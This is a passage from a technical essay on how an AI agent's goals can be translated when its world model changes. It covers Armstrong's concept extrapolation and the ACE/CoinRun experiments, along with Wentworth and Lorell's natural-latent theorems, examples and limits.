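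The corridor agent with the second goal has a small amount of added noise. It ranks the best cell correctly but gives another cell half the value. This is harmless in a corridor, but an agent that valued something that only resembled a happy person half as much as a real one would produce the substitute whenever doing so took less than half the resources.

One method may not handle all these cases. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that people have treated different problems as one. Some involve a change in the model's level of detail, and others a change in the physical or social context. Even changes in detail range from simple reductions to theories with no common measure. The extra-cell example is near the easy end of that range, so de Blanc's success with it is weak evidence that the method would handle harder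 shifts.

### Keeping several meanings open

Armstrong's later work starts from the idea that most concepts are bundles of features that usually occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which reliably accompanied permanent unresponsiveness and brain decay. Modern medicine separated these features, and an AI police officer with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The paper calls this kind of breakdown model splintering. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

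A concept may have one natural successor or several. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview, Armstrong said that the concept of energy before relativity has a clear continuation after it, while the everyday idea of temperature has at least two, a physical quantity and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. He formally defines a goal as splintering if it has no simple extension to the new model, or has several that agree on the old cases but disagree on new ones.

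The second corridor goal splinters in this sense. One candidate is "one step from the right end", with utilities (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and another is "two steps from the left end", with utilities (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). De Blanc's method combines them into a single score, whereas Armstrong would keep them separate until there was a reason to choose one.

New unlabeled data can show which candidate features are worth keeping. On AXRP, Armstrong gave the example of images in which a zero sits above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would also be enough to classify the images. The useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit" if the new images show a zero above a one, but others become relevant if the images mix the left and right halves of digits.

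The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) turns this idea into a training method. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which several classifiers learn to give the correct answers on the labeled data. The algorithm then finds the unlabeled examples on which the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples alone. The user has to set a minimum for how often the underlying concepts disagree in the new data. In tests on six datasets, ACE with this minimum set to 0.5 beat the rival methods when the concepts disagreed on at least half of the examples, but did poorly when they disagreed less often.

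ACE also depends on a form of the natural abstraction hypothesis. It pushes the boundaries between categories into regions that contain few examples, assuming that the boundaries of human concepts lie there too. If they don't, the algorithm may produce a set of neat candidates that does not include the intended one.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied an earlier version to an agent's goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the training levels, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. A standard agent got it in 59.13% of the new levels, hardly better than the 55.50% for a simple script that always moved right. The ACE agent explored 50 new levels without reward and produced two candidate reward functions, one for each meaning.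 An agent that maximized their average got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person identified the right candidate from two pictures, which takes one bit of information, the figure rose to 71.70%. The researchers did not compare these agents with one trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures came from a flawed goal and how many from poor play.

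Averaging works less well when the candidates are opposites. Filan, the AXRP host, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps reaching new lengths. The wish for a large bank balance could extend unchanged, or it could reverse when the blockchain reaches a certain length. Both extensions fit the past equally well, and their average is indifference. Armstrong replied that a sudden reversal is no more plausible than a sudden doubling, so these oddities should cancel out, and that people's other values do not behave this way. He compared the difficulty to the ordinary problem of induction. The comparison is fair, but it means concept extrapolation needs a prior standard for which extensions are natural.

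Armstrong thinks that asking a person to choose the extension is a stopgap for current systems. He considers getting the right extension onto the list a bigger challenge than choosing it. He also told AXRP that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail.

### Utility translation as an open problem

In Wentworth's general statement of the problem these methods address, someone has a utility function that depends on a latent in one model and wants its equivalent in terms of the latents of a model with a different ontology. Goals often depend on latents. For example, a person who pays a company to etch their name on a spacecraft leaving the solar system cares whether the name is really there, even if they will never find out.

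Wentworth distinguishes an easy and a hard version of the problem. In the easy version, both models have the same inputs and outputs, so the task is roughly to find latents that play the same role in each, as in de Blanc's corridor. In the hard version, the models may receive different data, and one agent may have to infer what another observes directly. Translating between them first requires working out where one model's sensors are in the other model's world. If one network learns from infrared photographs and another from ordinary ones, matching their concepts seems to require a detailed model of the scenes that both kinds of camera record. But people explain concepts to one another without such a model, so Wentworth suspects there is a more direct method.

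Some concepts have no counterpart in the new model. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. He thinks a general method probably exists, provided it is allowed to report an error in such cases instead of returning a wrong answer. De Blanc's φ cannot report an error, because the weights for each new state must add up to one, so every new state is treated as some mixture of old ones. A large remaining mismatch would be a warning, but the method gives no threshold for it.

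One critic argued that no general rule should settle these cases from outside, because the right translation depends on what the person would endorse. People often lose beliefs their values rested on, and an AI system could learn how they want to deal with that. Wentworth agreed that no way of handling the errors is obviously correct, but he expected a general method to work for most concepts. He suggested testing translations by passing a concept through a series of models, as in a game of telephone. He thought clean correspondences between models probably exist surprisingly often, but he did not yet know what criteria they should satisfy.

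## Natural latents: when an old concept can be computed from any new model

Wentworth and Lorell look for a guarantee that the value of an old concept can be worked out from the values of a new model's latents, whatever those latents are, within broad limits. Their 2025 paper shows that a concept has this guarantee exactly when it meets two conditions, and that the guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately.

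### Two models of the same observations

Alice and Bob have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover the observables X₁ and X₂, which might be two photographs of a room or the states of a machine at two times. Alice explains them with a latent Λᴬ and Bob with a latent Λᴮ, and the two latents may look nothing alike. If a model has many latents, its symbol stands for all of them together.

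Agreement on observables means that the two models assign the same probabilities to the observables:

Pᴬ(x₁, x₂) = Pᴮ(x₁, x₂) for all values x₁ and x₂.

The agents may disagree about anything else they can observe, but they must divide the shared observations into X₁ and X₂ the same way. The gambler at the dishonest casino does not meet this condition, because the one-die and two-dice models give different odds for successive rolls.

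Mediation means that the observables are independent once the latent is known: P(x₁, x₂|λ) = P(x₁|λ) · P(x₂|λ). Such a latent is called a mediator. For example, a die's bias is a mediator for its rolls. The condition applies to the agent's own model, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that it holds for both Alice and Bob.

Redundancy means that each observable alone is enough to determine the latent. For a redundant latent Λ′ there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

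Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1,

which is the same as H(Λ′|X₁) = H(Λ′|X₂) = 0. If X₁ and X₂ are small patches from a picture of a bike, the bike's color is roughly redundant, because either patch reveals it. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant.

The mediation condition sets a minimum on what a latent contains, and the redundancy condition sets a maximum. A mediator must include everything that X₁ and X₂ share, even partially, but it can also include irrelevant information, such as the result of an unrelated die roll. A redundant latent can include only what each observable reveals in full, but it can leave out any amount of that.

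Alice and Bob can also be the same agent before and after an ontology shift. Agreement on observables then means that the shift changes how the agent explains X₁ and X₂ but not the probabilities it assigns to their values. Before the shift, the agent doesn't know which new model it will have, so it needs a concept that it could compute from every Λᴮ that satisfies the assumptions.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

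The main theorem concerns any mediator Λ and any redundant latent Λ′ over the same observables. It concludes that Λ determines Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell compare the mediator to a pipe between the observables X₁ and X₂. All the information the observables share must pass through it. Both observables contain the value of Λ′, so that value must pass through the pipe too, and anyone who can see everything in the pipe can read the value there.

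When both conditions hold exactly, a short calculation proves the theorem. Fix a value λ of the mediator, and let p be the probability, given λ, that Λ′ has some value a.

1. Since Λ′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), the three statements Λ′ = a, f₁(X₁) = a and f₂(X₂) = a are always true or false together. Given λ, each therefore has probability p, and so does the combination of the last two.
2. Given λ, X₁ is independent of X₂, so f₁(X₁) is independent of f₂(X₂). The probability that both equal a is therefore p · p.
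3. It follows that p = p², so p is either 0 or 1.
4. This holds for every possible value a, so exactly one of them has probability 1. Knowing λ settles Λ′, which means that H(Λ′|Λ) = 0.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows for errors. The mediation error, ε_med, is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which the observables are independent given Λ. The redundancy errors are H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂), and ε_red is an upper limit on both. The theorem then becomes

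H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The proof builds a simplified distribution one piece at a time and keeps track of its divergence from the true one:

1. Start with a distribution in which Λ generates X₁ and X₂ separately. Its divergence from the truth is ε_med.
2. Add a copy of Λ′ that depends on X₁ alone. In the true distribution, other variables might also help to predict Λ′, but they cannot supply more than the H(Λ′|X₁) bits that X₁ leaves out. The divergence therefore grows by at most that amount.
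3. Add another copy of Λ′ that depends on X₂ alone. The divergence grows by at most H(Λ′|X₂).
4. Remove X₁ and X₂ from both distributions, which cannot increase the divergence. Only Λ and the two copies of Λ′ remain. The copies are always equal in the true distribution but independent given Λ in the simplified one, and the divergence between two such distributions is at least H(Λ′|Λ).

The second and third steps both use the Dangly Bit Lemma from *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier essay on the same mathematics. In Wentworth and Lorell's proof diagrams, each copy of Λ′ dangles from the observable that determines it.

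### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, since any latent that explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂ contains at least as much information. A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every other redundant latent. That makes it the largest redundant latent, which includes everything one could learn from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

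If two latents are both natural over the same observables, each determines the other. They can differ only in how they label their values, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do. If they are only approximately natural, each leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the other.

A latent that is both a mediator and redundant need not exist, although each kind always exists separately, since X₁ itself is a mediator and a constant is redundant. For example, two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias that correlates it with the other.

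### The translation theorem

The translation theorem applies when the two agents agree on observables and both agents' latents are mediators. Under these conditions, Λᴬ is a function of every Λᴮ that Bob could use if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from the main theorem. Alice's latent is redundant, so Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Bob assigns the same probabilities to the observables, so he is also certain that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are equal, even if he has never thought of them as a single quantity. Their common value is therefore a redundant latent in his model, and his own latent determines it because his latent is a mediator.

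For the "only if" half, suppose that Alice has the guarantee, which must hold for every latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which is a mediator because once we know X₁, we can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. These two facts are the redundancy condition. Alice's latent is a mediator by assumption, so it is natural.

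Without that assumption, Alice could get the guarantee with a useless concept. A latent that always equals 7 is a function of anything Bob might use, but it explains nothing. The "if" half, though, holds even when Alice's latent isn't a mediator, because any redundant latent is a function of Bob's mediator. A concept much coarser than the natural latent can therefore also survive the shift.

In the approximate version, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most his mediation error plus her two redundancy errors. Conversely, if Alice can guarantee that this uncertainty is at most ε bits, then each of her redundancy errors is also at most ε, as the choices Λᴮ = X₁ and Λᴮ = X₂ show. Small errors in the agreement condition are more troublesome, as the next section explains.

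A concept that fails these conditions might still be translatable into the model the agent actually adopts, but the agent has no guarantee of this beforehand.

### One shared bit and two private bits

The smallest interesting example uses three fair coins. X₁ consists of a shared coin and a private one, and X₂ consists of the same shared coin and a different private one. Writing the shared bit first gives these probabilities:

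| | X₂ = 00 | X₂ = 01 | X₂ = 10 | X₂ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X₁ = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The shared bit is an exact natural latent. We can determine it from either observable, and once we know it, only the independent private bits remain unknown. In the table, it is the label of the block that contains the outcome. Every exact natural latent has this form. The possible outcomes fall into blocks that share no row or column, and the observables are independent within each block.

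Suppose Alice uses the shared bit as her latent while Bob uses all of X₂. Bob's latent contains two bits, and he recovers Alice's by ignoring his private one. If Alice used all of X₁ instead, her latent would still be a mediator, but Bob could not compute her private bit, so H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) would be 1 bit.

Information theorists studied this structure long before anyone applied it to ontologies. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems based on common information* (Banerjee, 2015) uses the same example of a shared part and two private parts, and states the same two conditions for a common core that "perfectly resolves" a pair of variables. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner had defined the common information of two variables as, in effect, the entropy of their largest redundant latent. Aaron Wyner later proposed another measure, the least information about the pair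 that a mediator can contain.

The mutual information of two variables, which is the number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other, is at least Gács and Körner's measure and at most Wyner's. The 2026 essay *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* relates each bound to one of the conditions for a natural latent. When an exact natural latent exists, all three quantities are equal. In the example with three coins, each is 1 bit.

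*Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) describes a mechanical way to find the largest redundant latent when the table of probabilities is small. The method links each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that can occur with it, then gives each connected group of values its own label. If X₁ and X₂ are independent within every group, the label is also a mediator and therefore a natural latent.

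The theory needs error bounds to handle even a little noise. If X₂'s copy of the shared bit is wrong 1% of the time, every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, so the only exactly redundant latent is a constant. But the bit recorded in X₁ is still an exact mediator. X₁ determines it completely, and X₂ determines it to within 0.081 bits. Any mediator Bob uses therefore determines Alice's bit to within 0.081 bits, and the uncertainty equals this bound if he uses X₂.

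### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through the error bound using an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias. She initially treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median result, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables, the coin's bias is the mediator, and the median of the first batch is the approximately redundant latent.

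The mediation error is zero because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch usually has the same median, but a nearly fair coin can easily give mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the other. Wentworth and Lorell average over all possible results and calculate a redundancy error of 0.058 bits.

A rough estimate gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves serious doubt about the first median only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The chance of this is about 0.06, and in that case Carol is missing roughly one bit, so on average she is missing about 0.06 bits.

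For someone who knows the bias, the general formula then limits the uncertainty about the median to at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, and someone who knew the bias would guess the median wrong about 1.3% of the time.

The median is not itself a natural latent, because it leaves most of the dependence between the batches unexplained. If 900 of the first 1,000 flips are heads, roughly 900 of the next 1,000 will be too, but you couldn't predict that from knowing only that most flips were heads. Given the median, the batches still share nearly 3 bits of information.

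A finer summary explains more, but each batch determines it less reliably. For example, Carol could record whether the share of heads in the first batch was between 0 and 10%, between 10% and 20%, and so on. This would reduce the unexplained dependence to about 1 bit but raise the redundancy error to about 0.4 bits. With more flips she could use a finer summary, but she would face the same trade-off. So if the bias can take any value, it is a natural latent only in a fairly loose sense.

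### Dice, gases and slow variables

The trade-off disappears when the latent has only a few well-separated values. Suppose the observables are two batches of 100 rolls of the die that is either fair or loaded. The mediation error is zero, and either batch leaves less than 0.002 bits of uncertainty about which die it is. Any other mediator therefore leaves at most 0.004 bits of uncertainty. An agent could rebuild its whole theory of dice and still recover whether the die is fair or loaded, as long as its new latents explained why the batches resemble each other.

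This works only because each observable is a whole batch of rolls. A single roll leaves most of the uncertainty about which die was rolled, so the die's identity is far from redundant over single rolls. Wentworth and Lorell discuss 1,000 rolls of a die that could have any bias. Any 999 of the rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias, which is a weak form of redundancy, but the error bound for this form grows with the number of observables. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. Whether a concept is natural may therefore depend on how the data is divided into observables.

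Small differences in the definition of a latent can also matter. Wentworth and Lorell point out in an earlier essay that the exact average of all the rolls is not a natural latent, even though it is very close to the bias. Someone who knows the exact average and all the rolls but one can calculate the missing roll, so the average creates a dependence between the rolls instead of explaining an existing dependence. The last few digits of the average contain details about individual rolls, which a suitably rounded estimate of the bias leaves out.

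Temperature is a better-known example. Suppose a gas is at equilibrium in a fixed container, and the observables are the detailed molecular states of two small regions some distance apart. Each region has enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately redundant. It is also approximately a mediator, because molecular motion is chaotic and, given the temperature, the remaining details of one region reveal almost nothing about the other. If the pressure is also uncertain, the natural latent is the combination of pressure and temperature.

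The theorem then applies to latents that contain much more or much less information than the temperature. The full history of every molecule between the two regions would also be a mediator, so it must determine the temperature. The temperature must in turn determine whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C, because that is a redundant latent.

This example also illustrates an ontology shift. Suppose a physicist who thinks of heat as a fluid comes to explain it as the motion of molecules. If both theories assign the same probabilities to measurements in two parts of the gas, and the new theory explains all of the dependence between those measurements, the physicist can calculate the old temperature from the new variables, even though the new theory contains no fluid.

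The observables can also be states of the same system at different times. A Markov chain is a system whose next state depends only on its current one, and some chains have a part that changes much more slowly than the rest. For example, a molecule might bounce around inside one of two boxes connected by a tiny hole. After a while, its starting position within the box no longer matters, but it is almost certainly still in the same box. The box it occupies is then an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. If there is a 1% chance that it has changed boxes, the later state leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the original box, as in the example of the miscopied bit. After a much longer wait, the molecule could be in either box, and the two states would no longer share any information.

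### A weaker form of redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell first published the theory in 2023 with a weaker form of redundancy. It required only that someone who knew either X₁ or X₂ would learn nothing more about the latent from the other. The latent could remain uncertain even after both observations. A coin's bias meets this condition, but so does the bias combined with the amount of rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day. Such latents don't necessarily determine one another, because each may contain irrelevant noise that the others lack.

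A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 essay about the two definitions, suggested an example. Suppose your mirror fogs up at roughly the same temperatures that give you goose pimples. You can then learn the same thing about the temperature from either the mirror or your skin, but you can't learn its exact value from either. The temperature meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. A coarser latent, whether the temperature is in the range that fogs the mirror, approximately meets both.

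The essay presented a proof that such a replacement always exists, with errors at most about nine times as large. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen reported finding a fatal flaw in one step of the proof. They still believed the claim, because the worst case in their numerical searches multiplied the total error by only about 1.82.

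In August 2026, Lorell used AI models to produce a new proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. It shows that for two observables with finitely many values, whenever there is a latent in the weak sense, there is also one in the strong sense with at most 1,771 times its total error. Others soon reduced the factor to 96. This settles the question in principle, but the factor is still too large for much practical use. The weak latent's errors would have to total about a thousandth of a bit to guarantee a strong latent with a total error of about a tenth of a bit.

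### What the theorem changes in the paradox

The translation theorem contradicts premise 1 of the paradox, that a concept gets its content from its place in a model. A natural latent's relation to X₁ and X₂ is enough to identify it, however many connections it has to the rest of Alice's model.

Premise 2 can stay almost unchanged. The new variables can be nearly anything, provided they explain all the dependence between the observables. The theorem also shows how an agent can settle a concept before it knows the new ontology, which premise 5 seemed to rule out. The agent can check for mediation and redundancy in advance because both are properties of its current model. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this test to build theories whose concepts will carry over into later ones, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity. For this to work, the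 old theory would have to be right about two parts of the world, and the new one would have to account for all the interactions between them.

The theorem gives sensible results for the earlier puzzles. Quine's proxy functions are harmless because they only relabel a latent's values. The theorem doesn't guarantee a translation for Poincaré's "center of space" or for a hidden switch, because no measurement reveals where the center is and no sensor detects the switch. The person who wants their name on a spacecraft may also care about something without this guarantee. People care about many such things, so the theorem covers only some of the concepts that an agent's goals might need.

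Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a function from the new latents to the old concept exists, but gives no practical way to find it. Conditional entropy measures how much information is missing, not how hard it is to extract the rest. If Bob's latent were an encrypted copy of X₁, it would completely determine Alice's concept, but nobody without the key could compute the concept from it in practice.

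A designer who knew how Bob's model generates observations could get around this. The proof shows that every value of X₁ that is possible given Λᴮ leads to the same value of f₁(X₁), so the designer could generate any one of those values from Bob's latent and apply Alice's old rule to it. To do this with a trained neural network, the designer would still have to discover which part of its internal activity plays the role of Λᴮ and how the network gets from there to X₁. This is the unknown map from the AIXI-tl example.

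## Where the natural latent guarantee fails

The translation theorem assumes that an ontology shift leaves the agent's predictions about X₁ and X₂ unchanged. Yet agents often change ontologies because their old predictions were wrong. A chemist who considers water an element expects it to remain water when an electric current passes through it, while one who knows that water is H₂O expects the current to produce hydrogen and oxygen. We would like to say that both chemists have the same concept of water, even though their models disagree about the experiments that matter. One commenter on this research concluded that a complete theory of abstraction will need a weaker standard for calling two concepts the same.

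Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about X₁ and X₂, so their theorem can still apply when a model changes in other ways. Suppose a bottle contains either water or alcohol, and X₁ and X₂ each consist of the density and boiling point of one sample from it. Learning what water is made of need not change the odds of any of these measurements, and either sample reveals which liquid is in the bottle. The identity of the liquid is then a natural latent, and it survives the discovery. But this covers only the distinction between water and alcohol, so it doesn't settle whether heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron, counts as water.

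*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024), an essay on how two minds might arrive at the same categories, uses no probabilities. Like one version of condensation, it measures information by the length of computer programs. The observables are fixed strings of data. A latent is a mediator if it is the shared part of a nearly shortest description of all the strings, with a separate remainder for each one. It is redundant if it can be part of a nearly shortest description of each string alone. A short program can then compute any redundant latent from any mediator.

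Wentworth considers this version more robust to disagreement. A commenter asked why, since both agents still have to describe the same data. The version helps with an agent's old records, which stay the same when the agent's theory changes. It helps less with new experiments, because both agents' descriptions must be close to the shortest possible, and an agent that thinks water is an element has no short description of what an electric current does to it.

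### Predictions that almost agree

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows that agents who nearly but not exactly agree, as measured by KL divergence, do not always have nearly equivalent natural latents.

In his counterexample, the observables are two strings of a million bits each, the input and output of a communication channel. The output is a copy of the input if the channel works and unrelated random noise if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, because each agent gives the other's favored hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

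Alice can use the input as her latent. It is an exact mediator, and the output determines it to within about a billionth of a bit, since there is a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of losing a million bits. Bob can use a constant. He thinks the input and output are almost certainly unrelated, so a latent has almost nothing to explain, and his mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are natural to an excellent approximation, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

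A longer channel makes the mismatch worse. If the channel carries N bits and the tiny probability is 2⁻ⁿ, the agents' predictions differ by about *n* bits and their latents by N bits, while the errors are about N/2ⁿ. With *n* = 100 and N = 2⁵⁰, the predictions differ by about 100 bits and the latents by about a quadrillion. Alice is nearly certain that her two ways of computing her latent give the same answer. The proof of the translation theorem fails at the step that requires Bob to accept this, because he is nearly certain that the answers differ.

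Readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* disagreed about whether this is a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can lead researchers to replace their theory of the brain, so a little evidence can rightly cause a large ontology shift. Wentworth granted that Alice's and Bob's predictions are intuitively very different and that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness, but he was reluctant to give it up because he wanted to connect the theory to information theory and thermodynamics.

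Another reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses apart and use a separate ontology for each. This works well here if the latent is the input when the channel works and the word "broken" when it doesn't. This latent is an exact mediator for both agents. Either observable determines it except for whether the channel works, which leaves less than a ten-trillionth of a bit of uncertainty on average. The latent is therefore natural for both agents, and each of its values means the same thing to both. However, the definition of a natural latent doesn't require Bob to use it, and given the probabilities he assigns, a constant is almost as good.

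Wentworth's own repair uses resampling, a general method that *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes. One draws a new value of X₁ from its distribution given X₂ and a new value of X₂ from its distribution given X₁, then uses the pair as the latent. Alice's version nearly always contains the message, while Bob's nearly always contains noise, so their contents still differ by about a million bits. But the agents now differ by only about 100 bits, on average, over what a given value of the latent implies about the observables. In July 2024 Wentworth proved a similar bound for any two distributions. The bound grows with the number of observables, which matters little if there are only two or three.

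An agent can also check its latents for this weakness by varying the weights on its hypotheses. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), a latent that stays approximately natural as the weights change is also approximately natural under each hypothesis alone. Bob's constant fails this test because it would leave about half a million bits of dependence unexplained if he considered the two hypotheses equally likely. In the same situation, the latent that includes the word "broken" has a redundancy error of only 1 bit.

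Ordinary learning can expose the same weakness in agents who agree perfectly at first. If a latent is only approximately natural, a surprising observation can turn a negligible error in the link between the agents' concepts into a large one. This cannot happen if the latent is exactly natural, because a relation that holds with probability 1 still holds after any update.

### How the observations are divided

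Alice and Bob can agree on every probability and still fail to share a concept if they divide the data differently. In the example with three coins, each observable contains a copy of the shared bit and one private bit. Suppose Bob instead puts both copies of the shared bit in one part and both private bits in the other. His two parts are independent, so a constant mediates between them, but a constant doesn't determine the shared bit.

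Concepts that show up in many parts of the data are less fragile. For example, any two distant regions of a gas each reveal its temperature, so most ways of dividing up the gas would work. The agents also don't need to agree on a complete division. The main theorem applies if they can find two parts of the data that each reveal Alice's concept, and if Bob's latents explain the dependence between those two parts.

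One commenter proposed a looser kind of redundancy for concepts that no single part reveals. For instance, the first and second sensors might reveal a concept together, and so might the second and third. The main theorem does not extend easily to such cases. Both pairs include the second sensor's data, so a latent can make the pairs independent only by including all of that data.

An agent that changes its own ontology has an advantage over two separate agents because it keeps its old records and can still divide them into the same parts. But it still needs the new latents to explain the dependence between those parts.

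### Dependence the new model leaves unexplained

The mediation condition is hard to satisfy because Bob's latents have to explain all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂, including dependence unrelated to Alice's concept. Suppose the observables are two photographs of a room, and Alice's concept is whether there is a cat in it. If Bob's model leaves out the irregular pattern on the wallpaper, which appears in both photographs, his mediation error could be thousands of bits. The theorem then limits his uncertainty about the cat to thousands of bits, which is uninformative because that uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit anyway. Bob's model may still represent cats well, but the theorem gives Alice no reason to expect it.

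Choosing better observables can reduce this error. If X₁ and X₂ include only the parts of the photographs that show the floor, Bob's model no longer has to account for the wallpaper. But Alice would have to know in advance where to look for the cat, and Bob's model would still have to account for everything else the two views of the floor share.

Real models usually leave something out, so the errors in this condition are rarely zero. The errors are also measured in total bits, so a model that explains 99.9% of the dependence between two photographs that share a million bits still has a mediation error of a thousand bits. A guarantee about a one-bit concept is therefore easiest to get from small, carefully chosen observables and hardest from the full sensory data that a real agent would model.

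### When no natural latent exists

Even if Bob's model satisfies every condition, Alice may have no natural latent to translate. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Anyone who knows X₁ still needs 0.469 bits on average to state X₂, so the two observables share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Alice's main options have these errors, in bits:

| Alice's latent | Mediation error | Uncertainty given X₁ | Uncertainty given X₂ |
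|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ itself | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| A hidden bit behind both | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

A constant leaves all the dependence between X₁ and X₂ unexplained. X₁ explains all of it, but X₂ doesn't determine X₁. The hidden bit is the mediator that contains the least information about the pair. Each observable copies it independently with an error rate of about 5.3%, so the copies disagree 10% of the time. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* calculates that the hidden bit contains 0.873 bits of information about the pair, compared with the 0.531 bits that the observables share.

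A full explanation of the dependence between things often contains information that those things don't share. If one camera shows the front of an elephant and another shows the back, explaining all of the dependence between the pictures may require the elephant's exact position, including details that neither camera shows.

No function of the two bits has a smaller total error than X₁, whose error is 0.469 bits. The guarantee still partly holds, since Bob can guess Alice's bit correctly nine times out of ten if his latent is X₂. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of a wrong guess. The odds improve if each observable is a large batch of copies.

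Less noise does not always solve the problem when quantities vary continuously. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) examines two observables that follow bell curves and have a correlation ρ. It uses the weaker form of redundancy, in which the error is the information that one observable adds about the latent once the other is known. For any latent and any distribution, the errors obey this rule:

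sum of the two redundancy errors = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + mediation error.

Here I is mutual information, so the first term is the information the latent contains about the observables, and the second is the information the observables share. For the bell curves, every exact mediator contains at least log₂(1 + ρ) bits more than the observables share, so the redundancy errors add up to at least that much. As the correlation approaches 1, this minimum approaches 1 bit, or half a bit for each observable. The minimum error rises as the observables become more alike, until they are identical and it drops to zero because either one can serve as the latent.

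A die that could have any bias has the same half-bit error. If Alice sees one long run of rolls and Bob sees another of equal length, adding Bob's run to hers halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit of information however long the runs are. Tolerating some unexplained dependence reduces the error, but for nearly identical Gaussian observables, the best compromise still leaves each error at about a fifth of a bit. That is small if the observables share ten bits. It limits how precisely two agents can share a continuous concept more than whether they can share one.

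### Failed proofs and their repairs

Latents that are natural only in the weaker sense are easier to find in data, but they come with a weaker guarantee. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell could guarantee only that Bob could generate Alice's latent from his own with some added randomness. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) therefore offered a reward for a proof that whenever a weak latent exists, a strong one that is nearly as good also exists. Intuitively, discarding the random part of the weak latent should leave a strong one.

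The first attempted proof depended on a claim in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) about replacing a weak latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given X₂. Once X₂ is known, X₁ adds nothing about the new latent, so one of the two redundancy errors is exactly zero. The essay claimed that the other would grow by at most a factor of nine. Its proof scaled all the errors down toward zero, then replaced KL divergence with an ordinary geometric distance, which approximates it well when two distributions assign nearly equal probabilities.

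Harwood and Gillen found that the scaling step shrinks the probabilities along with the differences between them, so the probabilities do not become nearly equal. They also found counterexamples, including a family in which the error grows by an unbounded factor. This can happen because KL divergence gives rare outcomes little weight. An outcome that hardly ever occurs adds almost nothing to the original error, even if the latent works poorly there, but resampling can make that outcome far more common. Tiny mixtures cause a similar problem, because one agent can safely ignore a hypothesis that the other relies on.

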